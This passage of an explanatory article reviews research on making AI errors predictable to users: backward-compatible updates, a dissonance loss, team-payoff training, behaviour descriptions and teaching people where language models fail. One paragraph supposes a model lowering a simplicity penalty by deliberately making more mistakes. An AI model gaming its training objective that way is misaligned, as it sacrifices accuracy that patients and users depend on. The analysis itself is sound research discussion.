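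Per hundred patients, a user who knows model C's full rule earns $3.20, and one who knows only half of it earns $1.60. A user who knows model D's rule accepts its advice on 80 patients, including four for whom the advice is wrong, and earns $2.40. Model D is therefore the better choice if its users would learn its rule and model C's users would, on average, catch fewer than three quarters of model C's failures.

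A developer can't tell from the 2019 experiments which to expect. The experiments tested two-part rules without noise, and the only noisy rule with stray errors had three times as many stray errors as model D. The answer may also depend on users' tools. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could cope with a more complex boundary if they had a scratchpad that recorded and summarised the AI's errors as they occurred.

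### Keeping old successes after an update

Bansal and colleagues borrow the term backward compatibility from software engineering, where an updated system is backward compatible if older software still works with it. An update to an AI is locally compatible with a user's mental model if the new version is right about every case that she trusted the old version on and the old version got right. It is globally compatible if the new version is right about everything the old one got right. Global compatibility protects every user, whatever she believes, but a real update will rarely achieve it. The researchers therefore measure how close an update comes:

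C(h₁, h₂) = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version gets right)

Here h₁ is the old version and h₂ the new one. A score of 1 means the update introduced no new errors. The workshop paper says the score is 0 if all the errors are new, but by its formula a score of 0 means the new version fails on everything the old one got right.

The difference matters for the doctor whose 95% accurate classifier was replaced by a 98% accurate one that erred on the elderly. Out of 1,000 patients, the old version classified 950 correctly and the new one misclassifies 20. Even if all 20 errors are new, the compatibility score is 930/950, or about 98%. But if 100 of the patients are elderly and all the errors fall on them, the doctor now gets wrong advice about one in five elderly patients, the group on which she trusted the classifier most. The score counts new errors but doesn't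 measure whether they occur in cases users have stopped checking.

In the game with Marvin, Bansal and colleagues found that players who received an incompatible update from 80% to 85% accuracy scored lower than players who had no update. Under the game's payoffs, a player who knows the old rule earns $3.20 per hundred rounds. If the update only removes errors and she doesn't notice, she still earns $3.20 but misses another 20 cents by overriding advice that is now right. If Marvin's 15 remaining errors instead all move to objects she trusts, she accepts 65 right recommendations and 15 wrong ones, and earns only 20 cents per hundred rounds until she learns the new rule.

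To make updates more compatible, the researchers changed how the new version learns. A classifier usually trains by minimising a loss, L, which is large when it gives the right answer a low probability. They added a second term, called dissonance:

L_c = L + λ_c · D

D equals L on the training cases that the old version got right, and 0 on the rest. The developer chooses λ_c, which sets the size of the extra penalty for new errors. For example, if the new version gives the right answer a probability of 0.6, its ordinary loss is −ln 0.6, or 0.51. With λ_c set to 1, the total loss is 1.02 if the old version got that case right and 0.51 if it didn't. The researchers also tried penalising the new version for disagreeing with the old one, but the new version then learned the old one's mistakes as well as its correct answers. A stricter variant penalised disagreement only where the old version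 was right.

They tested the method on data about reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. They trained classifiers on 200 examples, then new ones on 5,000. Without the dissonance term, the new classifiers ranked cases better than the old ones, but their compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. Adding the term could improve compatibility somewhat with little loss of performance. Beyond a certain point, further gains in compatibility reduced performance much more.

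The low scores probably exaggerate the problem for mature products, because a classifier trained on 200 examples has few reliable successes for an update to preserve. For the lowest score, 0.40, if the new version was at least as accurate as the old one, the old one was right in at most about 62% of cases. With Marvin's payoffs, nobody would have learned to trust such a classifier in general, though they might have trusted it on some group of cases.

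A globally compatible update also preserves successes that a particular user never relied on. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), by Martinez and colleagues, adapts the penalty to each user to improve the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy. The results varied widely. In one set of tests, where the "users" were categories such as wives and husbands, one loss function improved the trade-off by 72% for one category and worsened it by 21% for another.

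### Training for the team's payoff

Compatibility preserves what the old version got right, so it can't help with a first release. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* trains a classifier to maximise the payoff that the person and the AI earn together. Its simulated user accepts advice only when the AI's confidence is above a threshold, which is 0.75 in the paper's main settings.

In the training objective, the team earns 0.5 below the threshold whatever the AI recommends (1 for the person's right answer, minus 0.5 for her effort). Above the threshold, right advice earns 1 and wrong advice loses 1, so the objective sets the team's payoff at 2h − 1, where h is the probability the AI gives to the right answer. The constant payoff below the threshold made training difficult. A classifier with random starting values had low confidence on most cases, so small changes to it did not change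 the payoff. Bansal and colleagues therefore started from a classifier they had already trained for accuracy.

On FICO's credit-risk data, this method lowered the team's realised payoff. The linear classifier trained for accuracy was right 73% of the time, and the team's payoff was 0.575. After retraining, the classifier was always unsure, and the team's payoff fell to 0.5, the same as the person would have earned alone. Yet the value of the objective improved from 0.487 to 0.500.

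The formula is part of the reason. If the AI is 80% confident on a group of cases and right on 80% of them, accepting its advice earns an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which is better than the 0.5 the person earns by solving them. But the objective credits 0.6 when the AI is right and −0.6 when it is wrong, an average of only 0.36, so training favours leaving these cases to the person. The same happens whenever a well-calibrated AI is between 75% and about 85% confident.

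Bansal and colleagues discuss the mismatch as a general problem in machine learning and show that better optimisation wouldn't remove it. They reduced each real data set to two features and searched exhaustively for the linear classifier with the highest realised payoff. This improved the payoff by 0.005 on hospital deaths and 0.007 on reoffending, but no improvement held up on new cases for the two credit data sets. Better training could therefore capture gains that the original method missed, but on these data sets the gains were tiny. No people took part, so the study didn't test whether real users would follow the threshold.

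The economists Bryan and Gans (2026) also conclude, in *Training AI for When Humans Will Use It*, that maximising an AI's unconditional accuracy is generally suboptimal. They treat the AI's prediction as one part of a "composite experiment" that also includes human checking and other sources of information. They find that a small change in economic conditions can abruptly change the best way to train the AI.

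An example with made-up numbers shows how both can be true. One AI is right 90% of the time on every kind of case. Another is right 99% of the time on half of the cases and 75% of the time on the rest, an average of 87%. The user knows which half each case belongs to. A mistake costs her $1, and she can pay to check a case and correct any error.

| Cost of checking a case | Average cost with the 90% AI | Average cost with the 87% AI |
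|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 5 cents | 3 cents |
| 19 cents | 10 cents | 10 cents |
| 30 cents | 10 cents | 13 cents |

When checking is cheap, a user checks only the cases on which the less accurate AI is weak, so that AI is worth more to her than its overall accuracy suggests. When checking is too expensive, she accepts everything, and the more accurate AI is better. A developer choosing between the two should switch completely to the more accurate AI once checking costs more than 19 cents.

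Training an AI to treat some errors as worse than others also fixes those priorities in the AI. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, compares this approach with training an AI to give accurate probabilities and applying the priorities afterwards. The second approach keeps the AI useful if priorities change, but people have to apply the right decision rule. When they find that too difficult, building the priorities into training can work better. A hospital that changes its follow-up programme every year would have reason to use the probabilities. If its staff misread probabilities, however, a built-in threshold might be better.

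### Training for simple or regular errors directly

None of these methods trains an AI to have a short failure rule or regular errors. The compatibility penalty preserves the old boundary whether it is simple or complicated. The team payoff encourages the AI to be right when it is confident. This may give the user a simple rule ("check it when it's unsure"), but the payoff does not measure how simply the errors can be described. In 2019, Bansal and colleagues called for more work on algorithms that ensure both properties, and a year later they described the team-payoff method as a first step.

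They also point to tree-based regularisation, which favours more interpretable models. Similarly, a developer could fit a decision tree during training to predict which answers a model gets wrong, and penalise the model when the tree has many branches or predicts badly. But a model could reduce this penalty by making more mistakes. If it gives wrong answers for half of the young patients in no obvious pattern, failing on all of them would make its error boundary simpler and less random. The training objective would have to reward accuracy strongly enough to prevent this.

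Even a modest penalty might move errors onto one easily described group. This is fine in Marvin's game, where pressing "compute" always gives the right label. In a hospital, the patients in that group would depend on doctors noticing the pattern and making good decisions without the AI.

### Describing the failures to users

Developers can leave a model unchanged and tell people where it fails. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, call such statements behaviour descriptions. These describe what the AI tends to get wrong, unlike explanations of why it gave a particular answer. The researchers argue that a description should be short, cover common or serious failures, and help the user decide what to do.

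Developers may not be able to fix a failure as soon as they know about it. Cabrera and colleagues argue that retraining a neural network to remove one failure can cause others, and that the extra training data may be expensive or hard to find. A description of the failure can help people in the meantime.

In a test of the idea, 225 online workers each labelled 30 items with no AI, with an AI, or with an AI and descriptions. The simulated AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, but on only two of five in one problem group and one of five in another. On items from those groups, workers given descriptions saw how often the AI was right about that type of item, so they didn't have to remember the rule or recognise when it applied.

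| Task | Groups the AI often got wrong | Accuracy with AI and descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | Under 50 words; more than three exclamation marks | Higher than with no AI, but lower than the AI's own |
| Labelling satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No significant difference |
| Identifying birds | Two kinds of wren; two kinds of woodpecker | Higher than with no AI, and higher than the AI's own |

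The descriptions didn't significantly raise overall accuracy compared with the AI alone in any task. The clearest evidence that they help comes from the woodpeckers. Workers who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than workers with no AI, and the descriptions prevented this. With satellite images, people were already right about 90% of the time and could spot the AI's errors without help.

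The results for fake reviews are more puzzling. A review is either truthful or deceptive, so if the AI gets one in five reviews of some type right, the opposite answer is right for the other four. A worker who reversed the AI's answer in both problem groups and accepted it everywhere else would have got 26 of 30 right, or 87%. Yet workers did worse on average than the AI, which got about 73% right, and the descriptions made no significant difference in the problem groups. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that workers didn't know whether to override the AI. Telling them that the opposite answer was usually right in those groups might have helped more than giving them a percentage.

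### Teaching people where a language model fails

Workers in that study had a developer's list of failures. For a language model, someone must first find the failures, and people must then recognise them in new questions. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) examined why earlier attempts to teach people these failures had disappointing results. According to the paper, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) found failure patterns automatically and taught them to people, which made people more accurate when they worked with an image model but not when they answered exam questions with a language model's help.

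One possible reason was that the language model's failures had no compact patterns. To check, Stringham and colleagues took questions that people had already sorted by school subject or maths skill, and calculated two numbers for each group. Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall in the group. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones. They treated a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model was wrong at least a third of the time.

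| Model | Questions | Groups worth teaching | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Maths exam subjects | 5 | 100% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Health exam subjects | 2 | 36.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | School maths skills | 5 | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o | School maths skills | 1 | 11.2% |

Compact patterns did exist, but a pattern that is easy to state may not be very useful. All five maths exam subjects passed the threshold, so the simplest lesson is "don't trust it with maths", but that doesn't separate the AI's wrong maths answers from its many right ones. There was only one pattern to learn for GPT-4o, and 89% of its errors fell outside it. The right threshold depends on the stakes. With Marvin's payoffs, overriding makes sense when the AI is wrong more than a fifth of the time, which is an error ratio of 0.25.

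The researchers then tested whether software could find these patterns without the labels. An AI judge scored how well each method's descriptions matched the known patterns, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). Asking GPT-4o what the failed questions had in common scored between 2.9 and 4.5, depending on the model and questions. The method from the earlier study, which groups similar questions and then describes each group, scored between 2.4 and 3.1. Stringham and colleagues found that descriptions scoring 4 were generally detailed enough, while those scoring 3 often left out something important. A method also loses no points for adding false patterns, which could teach users to reject good answers.

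Finally, they taught failure patterns to 20 people, using the earlier study's questions and descriptions. Before and after the lesson, participants said whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions. Error predictability, measured by how well these choices anticipated the AI's failures, improved for 18 of the 20 people, and the average gain was large and statistically significant (p = 0.0009). But everyone saw the same questions twice and there was no control group, so some of the gain could have come from seeing the questions again. The participants were also doctoral students in language technology and their friends, recruited after online workers gave unreliable answers in a pilot.

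The gains were uneven. Participants' accuracy in anticipating failures rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Participants seem to have applied descriptions to questions that didn't clearly match them. People can misjudge whether a question tests "logical reasoning", whereas a player who has learned "small circles" can see whether an object is a small circle.

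Stringham and colleagues didn't measure team accuracy again, so their result and the earlier finding could both be true. Suppose a user learns that the AI is wrong on about a third of the questions in some subject, but she can answer only half of that subject's questions herself. If she overrides the AI, her accuracy falls from about 67% to 50%. Marvin's players always had a way to get the right answer once they distrusted him. Knowing where a language model fails may help people only if they have another source of answers, such as a colleague or a reference book.

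### Lost accuracy, exploitation and outdated warnings

A more predictable AI can be a worse choice if it loses too much accuracy, as the comparison of models A and B showed. This objection applies to choosing or training a model for predictability, but not to describing the failures of a model already in use. Descriptions have other drawbacks. For example, finding the patterns takes time, and people reject good advice when they apply a pattern too widely.

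A failure rule that users can learn may also help people who want to deceive the AI. If a review site announced that its detector usually misjudges reviews with more than three exclamation marks, a fraudster could add them to fake reviews. The reviews in the experiment came from a fixed collection, so nobody was adapting them to the detector. An attacker could also discover the rule by trial and error, and then users would be safer if they knew it too. If attacks raised the share of cases in model B's failing group from 12% to 40%, a user who knew the rule would earn $2.40 per hundred cases instead of $3.52, while a user who accepted everything would lose $4.00. Random errors don't keep attackers out either, since someone who can try repeatedly will eventually get through.

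Predictable failures can also stop being predictable when the model changes. The skills that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o did poorly on differed enough that one model had five patterns worth teaching and the other had one. A warning written for the first could lead users to reject good answers from the second. Cabrera and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis after each update and giving users new descriptions. The jaggedness profiles that Google DeepMind researchers proposed would also need updating.

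Compatible updates would make outdated warnings less dangerous. If an update only removes errors, a user with an old warning checks some advice unnecessarily but doesn't face any new failures. But the AI can also begin to fail in new ways without an update, when it is used on a different kind of patient or when hospital practice changes. Bansal and colleagues therefore warn that accepting all of an AI's confident advice without thinking could be dangerous, which is how the simulated user in their team-payoff method behaves.
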